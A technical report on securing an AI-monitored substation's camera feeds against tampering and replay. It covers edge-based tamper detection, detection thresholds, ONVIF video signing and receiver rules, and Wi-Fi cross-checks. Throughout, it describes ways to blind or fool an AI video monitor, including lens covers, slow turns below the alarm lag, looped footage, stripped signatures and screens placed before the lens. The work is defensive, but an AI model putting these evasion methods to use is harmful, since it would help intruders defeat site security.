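The shielded pixels that reveal electrical interference cannot detect a bag over the camera, because they are dark whether or not the camera is covered. The camera still sends new, correctly signed frames on time, so every network and signature check passes. The person detector finds nobody because the frames show only the inside of the bag.

Turning the camera has the same result, and so does changing its focus until people are blurred. An attacker can also shine a lamp or laser into the lens, which turns part or all of the picture white. Similar problems happen by accident. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) mentions dust, strong wind, and cameras that fail to refocus when they switch between day and night modes.

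The substation's guarantee does not yet apply to a covered, turned or blurred camera, because the feed is not missing, old, altered or from the wrong camera. The owner should add a requirement that the operator's screen mark a camera unverified within 10 seconds after it stops showing its assigned area clearly. This should apply whatever the cause, because a truck parked in front of the camera can hide an intruder as well as a bag placed over it.

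Buying a system that meets a standard only partly solves the problem. *Graded requirements under BS EN 62676 Standards for CCTV* (2018), a guide for installers, describes four security grades. Systems at grades 3 and 4 must detect a lost view or a blinded camera, but only grade 4 systems must detect a large loss of contrast. The guide lists a time limit for detecting a lost signal but none for detecting a covered or turned camera, so the buyer has to specify one.

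### Comparing the picture with a stored view

The simplest check raises an alarm when the picture is too dark or too bright. Bosch Security Systems' *FW 6.30 Tamper Detection* (2016), a technical note on the company's cameras, explains that this misses a lot of tampering because a cover that is not fully opaque lets in plenty of light, and a flashlight held against the lens can register as less bright than a sunny day.

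The note recommends storing a reference picture and comparing only its edges with the current view. Edges are places where brightness changes sharply, such as the outline of a wall. The installer masks out trees and anything else that moves or changes with the seasons. The alarm stays on until the view matches the reference again. The method needs some edges that stay visible at all hours, and it may work better with separate references for day and night.

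### Counting the edges that disappear

Lee, Lee and Lim (2015), in *Unified Camera Tamper Detection Based on Edge and Object Information*, turned this idea into a single measure. Their program builds a background picture from recent video and marks its edge pixels. If the background has B edge pixels and K of them are still edges in the current frame, the share that has disappeared is

D = 1 − K / B

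If 3,000 of 6,000 edge pixels remain, D is 0.5. A cover hides edges, blur softens them and a turn moves them to other pixels, so all three raise D. The program sets a tamper flag when D exceeds its usual average by a set margin for about three frames.

A passing bus also hides edges, so the program leaves out the area behind moving objects. It does this only for objects below a certain size. Otherwise it would treat a cloth over the lens as a moving object and leave out the whole picture.

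The researchers covered, turned and defocused cameras by day and night, and the program detected 111 of the 115 events. It gave one false alarm in 51 hours of ordinary video, or 0.47 a day. That was far better than earlier methods, but it is about 14 a month per camera, and the substation's limit is one. One false alarm is also too few to give a reliable estimate of the rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no more than one a month per camera, the owner needs about three camera-months without a false alarm. Twelve cameras can record that much video in eight days, but the result would cover only the weather on those days.

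### Checking landmarks

Edge counts show that a view has changed but not how far the camera has turned. To measure the turn, a program can find landmarks (small distinctive patterns, such as the corner of a window) and compare their positions with those in a reference picture.

*Camera Tampering Detection for Outdoor IoT Systems* (Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster, 2026) describes a program that compares landmarks in the camera's picture with those in eight reference pictures, taken at different times of day and in different weather. If too few landmarks match, the program reports a fault and then measures sharpness to decide whether the picture is blurred or blank. If enough match, it calculates the camera's rotation from the landmarks' positions and reports the camera as turned when the rotation exceeds 50 degrees.

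That limit is much too loose for a fence. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a turn of two degrees moves everything by about 64 pixels. At 30 meters, the view shifts by about a meter, which may be enough to lose the edge of the strip. The owner should set the limit according to how much ground can safely go out of view.

### Predicting the missing frame

Frame prediction, which some detectors use to find unusual events, can also reveal tampering. Pan (2019), in *Physical Integrity Attack Detection of Surveillance Camera*, tested a variation called frame interpolation. A neural network reconstructs a frame from the ones before and after it. The program then averages the squared difference between the reconstructed and real pixels and treats a large average as tampering.

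Pan used footage from two cameras in moving train carriages, with passengers walking about and scenery passing the windows. Pan used about 90 percent of the footage for training and edited the rest to simulate attacks, which gave 20 altered samples and 7,833 normal ones for each kind of attack.

| Simulated attack | Interpolation: caught | Interpolation: false alarms | Next-frame prediction: caught | Next-frame prediction: false alarms |
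|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | 20 of 20 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 5 |
| Zoom | 20 of 20 | 1 | 20 of 20 | 5 |
| Blur | 10 of 20 | 7 | 18 of 20 | 5 |
| Shifted view | 19 of 20 | 2 | 19 of 20 | 7 |

Interpolation did better except on blur, where it missed half the cases. At one check a second, even its best false alarm rate, one in 7,833, would produce 11 false alarms per camera per day. An edited black frame is easier to detect than a real hand, which approaches the lens and leaves light around its edges.

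Prediction is also weak once a bag has covered the lens for a while, because the dark picture is then as easy to predict as a frozen one. The alarm should therefore stay on until the operator clears it. *Camera Tampering Detection using Generative Reference Model and Deep Learned Features* (Mantini and Shah, 2019) instead compares the live picture with one generated by a network that has learned the camera's normal view.

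### Datasets and recent results

The largest public test set for surveillance cameras is probably still the University of Houston's *UHCTD*. Mantini and Shah (2019) made it by editing covered, defocused and moved views into video from two outdoor cameras. Attarha and colleagues published 3,600 still pictures with real blur, rotation and obstruction. For *Authentically Distorted Surveillance Videos Dataset*, Ardila Franco, Bonilla Vergara and colleagues recorded video with the wrong focus or exposure. WoodScape shows dirty lenses on car cameras, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that people labeling such pictures may disagree about how dirty a lens is.

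Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, found no public dataset of continuous video in which somebody physically tampers with the camera. They tested their own rule-based detector on the Houston video, along with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network they partly retrained on footage from camera A.

| Detector | Test pictures | Tampered pictures caught | Normal pictures flagged |
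|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an older network | Houston, camera A | 86–88% | 28–29% |
| ResNet-18 | Houston, camera A, later days | 89.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Houston, camera B | None | None, at a 5% limit |
| Ma and colleagues' rules | Houston, camera A | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Attarha and colleagues' network | Their own stills | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Attarha and colleagues' rules | Their own stills | 90.7% | 9.7% |

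The best figure, 99.7 percent, is weak evidence of how well the network would work at a new site. Its training and test sets split the 3,600 pictures from the same ten days, so it had seen nearly the same scenes before it was tested. Detection can fail on another camera. On camera B, ResNet-18 caught no tampering at any setting that flagged at most 5 percent of normal frames.

Ma and colleagues' rules flagged a smaller share of tampered frames than of normal ones. The rules are meant to detect either a cover that removes fine detail and changes average brightness by a limited amount, or a sudden large change in brightness. Only 22 of the 576 tampering events fit those conditions, and the rules detected nine of those. The test may also be unfair to such rules, because Mantini and Shah's survey describes simulating covers with random texture, which can add detail where a real cloth would remove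 it.

For the substation, the sensible choice is to store a reference for each of the 12 cameras and, as a test, have a colleague cover, turn and defocus each one.

### Where to set the thresholds

Ma and colleagues tested a rule that raises a scene-change alarm when average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, jumps by more than a set amount. They replaced the scene in some clips and changed only the lighting in others. Varying the threshold showed a clear trade-off between missed tampering and false alarms.

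| Jump that triggers the alarm | Replaced scenes caught | Normal and relit scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56.3% | 20.0% |
| 80 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 28.8% | 6.3% |

Moving from 60 to 80 removes about two-thirds of the false alarms and loses few detections. Moving from 80 to 100 lowers the detection rate by another 20 percentage points and removes almost no more false alarms. A more sensitive method, which compared the whole distribution of brightness, caught every covered or replaced scene but also flagged every change in lighting.

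Another threshold is how much of the picture must change to trigger an alert. Senstar's product manual *Camera Tampering* gives a figure of about 25 percent of the scene. If the far end of a fence fills only a fifth of the picture, an attacker who covers just that part might stay below the threshold, so the check should measure the part of the picture showing the fence separately.

The last choice is how long a change must last before the system warns. An earlier calculation gave four seconds as the longest safe timeout for missing video, and the same limit applies to a blocked view. If the system checks once a second and warns after four failures in a row, a truck that blocks the view for less than three seconds won't trigger a warning. Bosch's reference check ran only every 10 seconds, which is too slow for this site.

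Long recordings are the only good test of false alarms. Ma and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary video, but they calculate that its true rate could be as high as 0.33 an hour, or nearly eight a day.

### Fog, headlights, spiders and trucks

Fog softens edges as defocusing does, but it usually thickens gradually and affects neighboring cameras together, whereas someone turning a focus ring blurs one camera in seconds. In either case, the operator needs a warning if the image is too blurred for the model to monitor the fence. When the cause is fog, the screen should show that it covers the whole site, so that nobody sends a crew to inspect one lens.

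A fault's effect depends on where it falls in the picture. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), a study of vehicle cameras, found that covering part of a lens may barely reduce a detector's overall score unless the cover hides the objects it is meant to detect.

Headlights can suddenly but briefly brighten the picture and set off a false alarm. Ma and colleagues' detector can pause its scene-change alarm after a sharp jump in brightness, which cut false alarms in one simulated test from 76.7 to 21.7 percent of clips. The pause must require a larger jump than the alarm does, because otherwise every change big enough to trigger the alarm would also pause it. An attacker could also flash a light to start the pause and then turn the camera, so the system should compare the view with the stored reference as soon as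 the pause ends.

Insects near the lens rarely block it for four seconds, but a spider may stay all night, and its web can glow under the camera's infrared lamp. *A computer vision based approach for reducing false alarms* (Hebbalaguppe, 2014) attributes 20 to 50 percent of false alarms in motion-triggered systems to spiders, depending on season, lighting and camera. *Camera's IR LED At Night Attracts Insects*, a trade forum discussion, suggests mounting the lamp a foot or two from the camera. Regular cleaning is still necessary.

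The system should keep a warning active while a parked truck blocks the strip. The operator may acknowledge the warning to silence it, but the feed should stay marked as unverified.

When a crew deliberately re-aims a camera, someone has to check the live picture and approve it as the new reference. Attarha and colleagues' rules would need a few new normal pictures, while their neural network would need a new set of faulty ones. A camera that patrols between fixed positions needs a reference for each position. In *Tamper Detection for Active Surveillance Systems*, Tsesmelis, Christensen and colleagues developed separate detectors for defocusing, covering and displacement on cameras designed to move.

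### A turn too slow to notice

Many detectors update their reference continuously so that sunset does not raise an alarm. But a lasting change, including tampering, can then become part of the reference, and the detector stops flagging it. Lee and colleagues prevent this by locking the alarm on after 600 frames of tampering, about 20 seconds, until an operator clears it. Ma and colleagues never add a frame to the reference while an alarm is active.

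Neither measure stops a camera that turns slowly enough never to trigger the alarm. Suppose the reference moves a fraction α of the way toward the current view every second, and the picture shifts by v pixels a second. The reference settles at a constant distance behind the picture:

lag = v / α

With α = 0.01 and an alarm at 20 pixels, any turn slower than 0.2 pixels a second goes unnoticed. At just under that speed, a scene 1,920 pixels wide moves out of view in about two hours and 40 minutes. An intruder who controls a motorized camera could turn it this slowly, and a loose bracket might let a camera drift as far over months.

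A second reference that never updates catches the turn, triggering an alarm after about 100 seconds with the same 20-pixel limit. The system can use the updating reference to handle changes in light and the fixed one to check the positions of a few permanent landmarks.

### Switches, motion sensors and neighboring cameras

Physical checks detect some of what the picture cannot show, and miss much of what it can.

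| Attack | Housing switch | Motion sensor | Picture check | Neighboring camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag or paint over the lens | No | Only if the camera shakes | Yes | Can see the person doing it |
| Camera pulled off its mounting | Yes, if fitted there | Yes | Yes | Can see the person doing it |
| Slow sideways turn | No | Often no | Only with a fixed reference | Perhaps |
| Focus changed through a stolen login | No | No | Yes | No |
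| Laser from outside the fence | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |

A housing switch opens when somebody removes the cover or takes the camera off its mounting. It rarely gives a false alarm except during maintenance. According to the trade magazine FMJ, a British code of practice for monitored cameras has two levels, and the higher one includes detecting removal from the mounting.

An accelerometer, a common motion sensor, measures shaking and the direction of gravity, so it detects a blow or a tilt at once. It can miss a smooth sideways turn, which leaves the direction of gravity unchanged, and wind or passing trucks can cause false alarms.

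Mounting cameras higher puts them out of reach of hands and bags but doesn't protect them from lasers. It also makes people harder to detect. Raising a camera from 4 to 8 meters makes a person 10 meters away look about a quarter shorter, and the image shows more of the head and less of the body.

Overlapping views help more than any of these methods because they can give warning before the tampering starts. The substation's eight perimeter cameras form a ring, so the installer can aim each one to include the next camera and the foot of its pole. Anyone who walks up to a camera then has to cross another camera's view. If the cameras were in a straight line, the one at the end would not be in any other camera's view. The overlap takes up some of each camera's view, so a long fence may need an extra camera or two.

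Neighboring cameras can also help distinguish headlights from a flashlight held against a lens, because headlights usually brighten both views and the flashlight brightens only one. Checking whether both cameras detect the same person is less useful. If each detects 95 percent of people and their misses are independent, exactly one of them will miss a visitor 9.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a single disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. At a site with a few visits a month, several disagreements could take weeks to accumulate.

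## Proving that video is genuine and current

An attacker who replaces a camera's live feed with last night's footage can hide an intruder from the model without going near the camera. The old footage can pass every check on the camera's view because it shows the right stretch of fence, in focus, with nothing over the lens.

### Why replay is hard to see

An empty corridor or a fence strip under an infrared lamp looks the same on Tuesday night as it did on Monday night. Suppose a program examines ten-minute clips of the fence, and the owner sets it to flag only one quiet clip in 1,000. A replayed clip is a genuine quiet clip, so the program will flag only about one in 1,000 replayed clips too. A better model does not help, because the picture contains no error to find.

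The attacker still has to choose the footage carefully, because rain, snow or a van that has since driven away could expose the substitution. A 30-second loop that runs for ten minutes shows the same events 20 times, and software can look for such repetition. But an attacker who has collected footage for a few weeks can choose a night with similar weather and play hours of it without repeating anything.

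A running clock in the corner of the picture doesn't prove that the video is current. In a student project at Sandia National Laboratories, Gilmore looped video from three network cameras and found that an attacker could lay the original timestamp over the loop (*Live Editing of Network Streams*, 2016).

### The 2013 and 2015 demonstrations

Researchers have been replacing security camera video, as thieves do in heist films, for almost 20 years. Schneier's *Hacking Security Cameras* describes how two researchers at the security firm ProCheckUp changed which video file an Axis camera played. In another early demonstration, described by Security Magazine, a hacker replaced the live feed from a Cisco system with a still picture of the room while someone reached in and took a water bottle.

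Craig Heffner's 2013 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Exploiting Network Surveillance Cameras Like a Hollywood Hacker*, presented flaws in cameras from six manufacturers, including D-Link and Cisco. The flaws gave a remote attacker full control of the camera, and Heffner used that control to freeze and modify its video. According to NDTV, he told reporters that he had found hundreds of thousands of cameras reachable over the Internet, though that figure may include cameras without these flaws.

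Two years later, at the DEF CON hacking conference, Eric Van Albert and Zach Banks attacked a camera's network cable instead of the camera itself. *Looping Surveillance Cameras through Live Editing of Network Streams* (Van Albert and Banks, 2015) describes a device that clips into a live cable without breaking the connection. The device first monitors the traffic between the camera and the recorder without changing it, then alters it in both directions while imitating each device to the other. The researchers used it to loop a camera's footage with "practically no interruption in service", so a frame-age alarm that waits 3.5 seconds would probably not go off. The news agency AFP reported in *Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks* (2015) that the device cost about $500. An attacker needs physical access to the cable only once and can then control the device remotely.

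Forescout's substitution of footage in 2019 also took place on the network, whereas Heffner's false video came from the real camera.

### Has anyone used it in a real attack?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals or armed forces looping surveillance video to cover a break-in or an attack. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful replay leaves a recording that shows nothing unusual.

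The closest military case involved sensor readings rather than video. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the machines. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the loop reached the control room screens and would also have deceived any software that raised alarms from those readings. An AI monitor that receives looped video is in the same position as that software.

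Criminals have defeated face recognition by replacing a camera's picture with false video. The Star (2021) reported that a group in China had made millions of yuan from fake tax invoices after deceiving a government identity check. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two suspects turned stolen photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked, then used a modified phone to send these to the check instead of live camera video. More recently, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) records that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made over 50,000 face videos for similar frauds. Because the videos were artificial, these frauds were not replay attacks in the strict sense.

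A fraudster can repeat that attack thousands of times from a desk, while a burglar would have to prepare each site separately. In known wartime intrusions, attackers have mostly used cameras to watch people. Security Management notes, for example, that Israeli intelligence used traffic cameras in Tehran to learn the routine of Iran's supreme leader before his assassination. Replay is therefore probably rare in ordinary burglaries. The owner of a substation that a government might want to sabotage should still plan for it, since Stuxnet's makers did that kind of preparation for their target.

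### Protecting the connection

The simplest way to substitute false video is to unplug a camera and plug in a laptop. GNUCITIZEN's *Hacking Video Surveillance Networks*, an early blog post on the subject, argued that surveillance software of the time would never detect the swap. Port authentication prevents this by keeping the switch port closed until the connected device proves its identity, usually with a certificate. However, many switches check only when a device connects, so an attacker can place a device between the camera and the switch, let the camera log in, and then alter its traffic.

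TLS and SRTP, described earlier, protect what the camera sends after it has logged in, so with them in place Van Albert and Banks's device could only have interrupted the video. They also give some assurance that the video is current. If the camera and the receiver agree on new keys for every session, the receiver rejects packets recorded in an earlier one. Setting up TLS across several brands of camera used to be awkward. Security Buyer's *ONVIF introduces TLS Configuration* describes an addition to the industry's common standards that lets management software configure TLS on any camera that supports it.

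Securing the connection protects video only until it reaches the receiver, so an intruder who controls the recorder can still alter the video or show old footage. A signature on the video itself travels with the frames, so it continues to protect them beyond the receiver.

| Attack | Authenticated port | TLS and SRTP | Signed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop in place of the camera, sending its own video | Blocks it | Block it | Reveals it |
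| Device in the cable, altering frames | Usually no effect | Block it | Reveals it |
| Device in the cable, sending old footage | Usually no effect | Block it | Reveals it only with a freshness rule |
| Recorder that edits video before passing it on | No effect | No effect | Reveals it |
| Recorder that passes on old footage as live | No effect | No effect | Reveals it only with a freshness rule |
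| Intruder in control of the camera | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The substation needs both kinds of protection. If the owner can afford only one at first, it should be the secure connection from each camera to the AI server, because this connection stops replay on the cable without any further rules.

### How ONVIF Media Signing works

ONVIF is an industry group whose standards let cameras and software from different manufacturers work together. Its *Media Signing Specification* (2026), version 26.06, sets out how a camera signs its video. The method uses a hash function, written H below, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different code.

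The camera signs one group of pictures at a time:

1. It hashes the group's first, complete frame I to get an anchor, h = H(I).
2. It hashes each later frame F and then hashes the result together with the anchor, which gives H(h, H(F)). A frame copied from another group will not match, because its code depends on a different first frame.
3. It hashes the whole list of codes to get a single code for the group. The receiver can then check the group with one comparison, and needs the list only if that comparison fails.
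4. It puts the list and the group code into a document. It adds the anchor of the previous group, the start and end times, and a counter that rises by one with each document.
5. It hashes the document and signs the result with a private key, ideally one stored in a secure chip. It then inserts the document and signature into the video, in a type of message that ordinary players ignore.

Each group's counter and its link to the previous group protect the order of the groups. If somebody cuts out group 7, the counter jumps by two, and group 8 still contains the anchor of group 7, which does not match group 6. The end time, which ONVIF added in December 2025, is the time of the next group's first frame, so any difference between one group's end time and the next group's start time reveals a gap.

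(Strictly, the camera hashes the units into which the encoder divides the video. One frame may take up several units, but the calculation works in the same way.)

The receiver checks a signature with the camera's public key, which the stream includes along with certificates that tie the key to the camera and its manufacturer. The stream leaves out the root certificate on which the others depend, because a forger could supply a false one. The owner has to obtain the root from the manufacturer and install it, since ONVIF does not run a store of trusted certificates. Owners can also load their own signing keys and certificates. Each camera has its own key, as Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025) explains, so a signature can identify a single device.

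The receiver verifies the certificates, then the signature, and then hashes the frames itself and compares the results. There are four possible outcomes:

- Authentic: every code matches, the order is right and nothing is missing.
- Authentic with missing units: everything that arrived is genuine, but some of the video did not arrive.
- Not signed: the stream contains no signing messages.
- Not authentic: anything else.

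The signature does not cover the settings in the stream that a decoder needs to rebuild the picture, such as its dimensions. ONVIF leaves them out because recorders legitimately store and reinsert them. According to the specification, these settings can affect what a viewer sees. At the substation, the AI server should compare them with an approved copy, as it does with the camera's other settings.

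### What signing costs in data and delay

Suppose a camera sends 30 frames a second in groups of 60, and each frame needs one 32-byte hash. The list of hashes then adds

30 × 32 × 8 = 7,680 bits a second, or about 7.7 kbit/s

A 256-byte signature every two seconds adds another 1 kbit/s, and the certificates and remaining fields add a little more. The list adds about 0.2 percent to a 4 Mbit/s stream.

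The specification lets cameras reduce this data by leaving out the list and sending only the group code, but the reduction is not worthwhile for live monitoring. If the network loses one frame in 10,000, about 0.6 percent of 60-frame groups will lack at least one frame (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰), which is roughly 260 groups per camera per day. The list lets the receiver tell that one frame is missing and the other 59 are genuine, whereas without it the whole group fails verification and the receiver cannot distinguish a lost packet from an attack.

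The delay in checking the video matters more than the extra data. The camera cannot finish the list until the group ends, so the receiver cannot fully check the group's first frame until at least two seconds after it was captured. Signing and transmission might take another 0.7 seconds, and a warning takes two seconds to reach the operator. If an attacker switches to false video at the start of a group, the warning therefore appears after about 4.7 seconds, within the substation's 10-second limit.

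A slow camera may sign only every third or fourth group, which the specification permits, and each signature then covers all the groups since the last one. The warning takes up to 8.7 seconds if the camera signs every third group, but up to 10.7 seconds if it signs every fourth, which is over the limit. Long groups also delay the warning, and ONVIF recommends splitting any that last more than five seconds. A buyer should therefore ask for the longest time between signatures, because a data sheet that lists only "signed video" doesn't give it.

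If the model detects a person in frames that the server has not checked yet, it should raise the alert at once, since the worst result is a false alarm. Only a finding that nobody was there has to wait until the server has checked the signature.

### What buyers can get now

The specification dates from December 2024, but products need a separate "add-on" before they can claim to conform to it. ONVIF (2026) published a release candidate of the add-on on August 26, 2026, together with open-source code for signing and checking. ONVIF's question-and-answer page, *Media Signing Add-on*, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The add-on was still a release candidate in early December, so no product could yet claim conformance. The add-on covers live video in the H.264 and H.265 formats, but not sound.

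Even the final label may cover less than buyers expect. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on (Release Candidate)* requires conforming management software to find out whether a camera can sign video, turn signing on, and receive the signed video with the information needed to check it. The software does not have to check the signatures itself. ONVIF describes that as the job of a media player, which suits an investigator who opens a clip weeks later but does not help an operator watching live. The substation's purchase contract should require the AI server to check every group as it arrives and to mark the feed unverified when a check fails.

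Some manufacturers already have their own versions of video signing. Axis' *Signed Video* shows that signing is off by default on the company's cameras and that an administrator can turn it on. The owner should add this setting to the approved copy of the camera's settings, because an intruder with the administrator's password can turn signing off again.

### Rules for the receiver

ONVIF's check shows which key signed the video and whether anyone has changed it since, which is enough for an investigator. A live monitor needs further rules, because the check does not show that the video is live or that it comes from the camera the operator selected.

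| Problem | Result of ONVIF's check | Rule at the receiver | Does cryptography solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has removed the signatures | Not signed | Mark the feed unverified if this camera should sign | Yes |
| Old footage with valid signatures | Authentic | Check the end time and the counter | Yes |
| The camera's clock is wrong | Authentic | Compare it with the receiver's clock, or send a random number | Partly |
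| Video from another genuine camera | Authentic | Accept only the certificate listed for this position | Yes |
| Someone has stolen the signing key | Authentic | Reject the certificate | Only after someone discovers the theft |
| An intruder controls the camera | Authentic | None that relies on the signature | No |
| A screen in front of the lens | Authentic | None that relies on the signature | No |

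#### Removed signatures

Anyone who can alter the stream can delete the signing messages without changing the picture, and the specification says this is easy. The receiver therefore needs a list of the cameras that should sign, and it must never accept unsigned video from any of them.

Ordinary packet loss will sometimes remove a signature. If the network loses one document in 1,000, a camera that sends one every two seconds will lose about 1,300 a month, and the substation's limit is one false warning. The receiver can instead treat a group without a signature as two seconds of missing video and apply the existing rule, which triggers a warning when more than 3.5 seconds are missing from any five. One lost document then causes no warning, but two in a row do. This would cause about 1.3 false warnings a month if losses are independent, and more if they come in bursts. The specification lets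 cameras send each document twice, which should reduce false warnings to nearly zero. A document that arrives with a wrong signature should still trigger a warning immediately.

An attacker could use this tolerance to replace a single group and delete its signature. That would hide two seconds of a five-second crossing, leaving three seconds of genuine video when the model needs only one.

#### Old footage

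To reject a replay, the receiver compares each document's signed end time e with its own clock. It accepts the group only if

−0.5 ≤ now − e ≤ 2 seconds

The upper limit allows for the usual 0.7 seconds of signing and transmission, and the lower limit for a camera clock that runs slightly fast. When the receiver accepts a two-second group, the first frame is then at most about four seconds old, apart from any clock error. The owner can use this figure as the stated delay in the definition of freshness.

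The receiver should also require the counter to rise. If the last group was number 905,000, a recording of group 5,000 fails even if its date looks right. The counter has 32 bits, so at one group every two seconds it would take 272 years to return to zero. The receiver has to save the latest value on disk, or an attacker could restart the receiver and replay an old group. Some cameras may reset the counter when they restart, so after an unexplained camera restart, the feed should stay unverified until the receiver has set up a new authenticated session with the camera.

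#### A wrong clock

A camera whose clock loses a second a day will fail the two-second rule on its second day, so these limits work only if the clocks stay synchronized. An attacker could also set a camera's clock a week ahead for ten minutes, so that the camera signs ten minutes of footage of an empty fence with next week's date. The receiver should detect the wrong time as this happens. If the receiver was switched off, the attacker can replay the footage a week later and it will pass the time check, but the receiver can still reject it because its counter value will be too low by then.

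The receiver can check that video is current without relying on the camera's clock. It sends the camera a fresh, unpredictable number every few seconds, and the camera includes that number in the next document it signs. A recording made before the number was generated cannot contain it. ONVIF's standard has no such exchange. The text of version 26.06 still describes a field for manufacturers' own signed data, which could carry the number, but the revision history lists that field as removed. For now, a new TLS session gives a similar assurance for video that comes straight from the camera, because both ends contribute random numbers when they set up the session.

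#### The wrong camera and stolen keys

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a genuine camera signed the video, but an attacker can buy another camera of the same make and point it at a similar fence, and its signatures will be valid. Installers should record each camera's certificate with its position, and the receiver should accept no other certificate for that feed. Whoever replaces a camera has to update this record as well as the reference picture.

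Someone who copies a camera's private key can sign any video with any date. Keeping the key in a secure chip makes copying much harder, and giving each camera its own key limits the damage to one camera. If the real camera is still connected, the receiver may get two different documents with the same counter value, and should then mark the feed unverified. If the thief has cut off the real camera, the receiver can't detect the theft from the signatures. Once the owner learns of the theft, the receiver must stop accepting that camera's certificate.

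A certificate's expiry date does not stop a thief from forging recordings with a stolen signing key. ONVIF recommends checking the certificate's dates against the claimed recording date, because otherwise all old footage would eventually fail verification. The thief can therefore claim a date on which the certificate was valid. For live video, the receiver should check the certificate against today's date.

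### When the camera signs a false picture

Heffner's attack would still work under all these rules. The secure chip protects the key from copying, but it signs whatever hash the camera's software gives it. An intruder who controls that software can replace the frames before the camera hashes them, and the altered video will have the right certificate, the current time and the next counter value. Signed firmware and prompt updates make the software harder to take over. The receiver needs evidence from outside the camera, such as a neighboring camera's view, to detect replaced frames.

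An attacker can play a recording on a screen in front of the lens without having any control over the camera. The camera then signs its footage of the screen, and the signature is valid. Models do respond to filmed screens. Chang and Li, in *Research and development of general technical specifications for video surveillance systems*, propose testing the AI in coal-mine cameras partly by having the cameras film test videos played on a screen.

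The screen does not have to be large. At a distance d from a lens with a viewing angle θ, it must be

w = 2d × tan(θ / 2)

wide. For a 60-degree view and a distance of 30 centimeters, that is about 35 centimeters, the width of a large laptop's screen. Getting a convincing picture is harder. A camera focused on a fence 30 meters away will probably blur a screen that close, and the edges of the recorded scene have to line up with the stored reference. The attacker also has to bring the screen into place without setting off the four-second rule for a blocked view.

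Some cameras for photographers can distinguish a real scene from a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* measures depth to verify that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat picture. As of December 2026, it works only for still photographs. A surveillance camera with a depth sensor could make a similar check, but at the substation, relying on the overlapping views is cheaper, and they would show the person carrying the screen.

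## Checking a feed against radio, lighting and power-grid signals

Many older cameras cannot sign video, and a signature proves little once an intruder controls the camera. In both cases, the owner can compare the video with a second record of the same place and time. If the video shows an empty room while another sensor detects somebody moving, one of them is wrong. The comparison is useful only if the attacker does not also control the second record.

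A neighboring camera can supply that record, but an attacker who has broken into one camera may have broken into the other too. Researchers have therefore tried other evidence, including Wi-Fi signals, small drifts in the frequency of mains electricity, and the flicker of lamps set to a secret pattern.

### How Wi-Fi reveals movement

A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver along several paths, some reflected off walls, furniture and people. The reflections strengthen or weaken one another, and the effect differs slightly across the radio frequencies the signal uses. Receivers measure this pattern, known as channel state information, to decode data. The pattern stays nearly constant in an empty room and fluctuates when somebody moves.

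*SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) used these fluctuations to detect looped video. One laptop sent a Wi-Fi packet to another every millisecond, and a program tracked 25 points on the body of the person on camera. When the Wi-Fi signal shows movement, the system compares three features of the movement in the signal and the video. The Wi-Fi signal triggers the comparison because an attacker may have replaced the video.

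| Feature | Largest difference that counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Start time | 2.5 seconds |
| End time | 2 seconds |
| Main frequency of repetition | 0.25 Hz |

The system finds the frequency from the body point that moves most and the part of the radio signal that fluctuates most. If somebody claps 1.6 times a second, both should repeat at about 1.6 Hz. Each matching feature adds one point to the score, and a low average score over several movements suggests that the video is a loop.

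The researchers tested this in a 4.9-by-2.6-meter office. Four participants each performed three scripted activities 21 times: raising and lowering an arm, thumping a fist on a table, and clapping. To simulate attacks, the researchers paired the Wi-Fi data from one activity with video of another. Genuine pairs averaged 2.5 to 2.8 points, and mismatched pairs averaged about 0.8.

The best result was a detection rate of 98.8 percent with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but it required five movements. With only one movement, the detection rate was 36 percent at the same false alarm rate. Each movement lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so five took at least 50 seconds.

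The false alarm rate is also less certain than it looks. The experiment produced 252 genuine recordings, so a single false alarm among them would be a rate of 0.4 percent. The researchers joined recordings at random into sequences of five, which gives many combinations but no new evidence about how people move.

### Beyond one small office

The experiment shows little about crowded rooms. If several people are moving, the body point that moves most may belong to one person while another person causes the strongest radio fluctuation. The video and radio records would then disagree even though the video is live.

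The scripted activities also had steady rhythms at least 0.4 Hz apart, which made them easy to distinguish. Someone searching a drawer or walking across a room may have no clear rhythm.

A larger space raises other problems. The laptops were only 1.6 meters apart. Lakshmanan and colleagues expect each new site to need its own thresholds. Movement outside the room can also cause false alarms. A receiver 0.9 meters from a corridor detected people there, while one 3.6 meters away did not. The example substation's fence has no wall around it to block the signals, so passing trucks and animals might disturb the measurement.

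The substation's task may be easier in one respect, because an attacker there would replay footage of an empty strip, and the system would only have to notice movement in the Wi-Fi signal and none in the video. SurFi's simulated attacks always had movement in both, so they do not measure how well SurFi would detect movement that appears only in the Wi-Fi signal.

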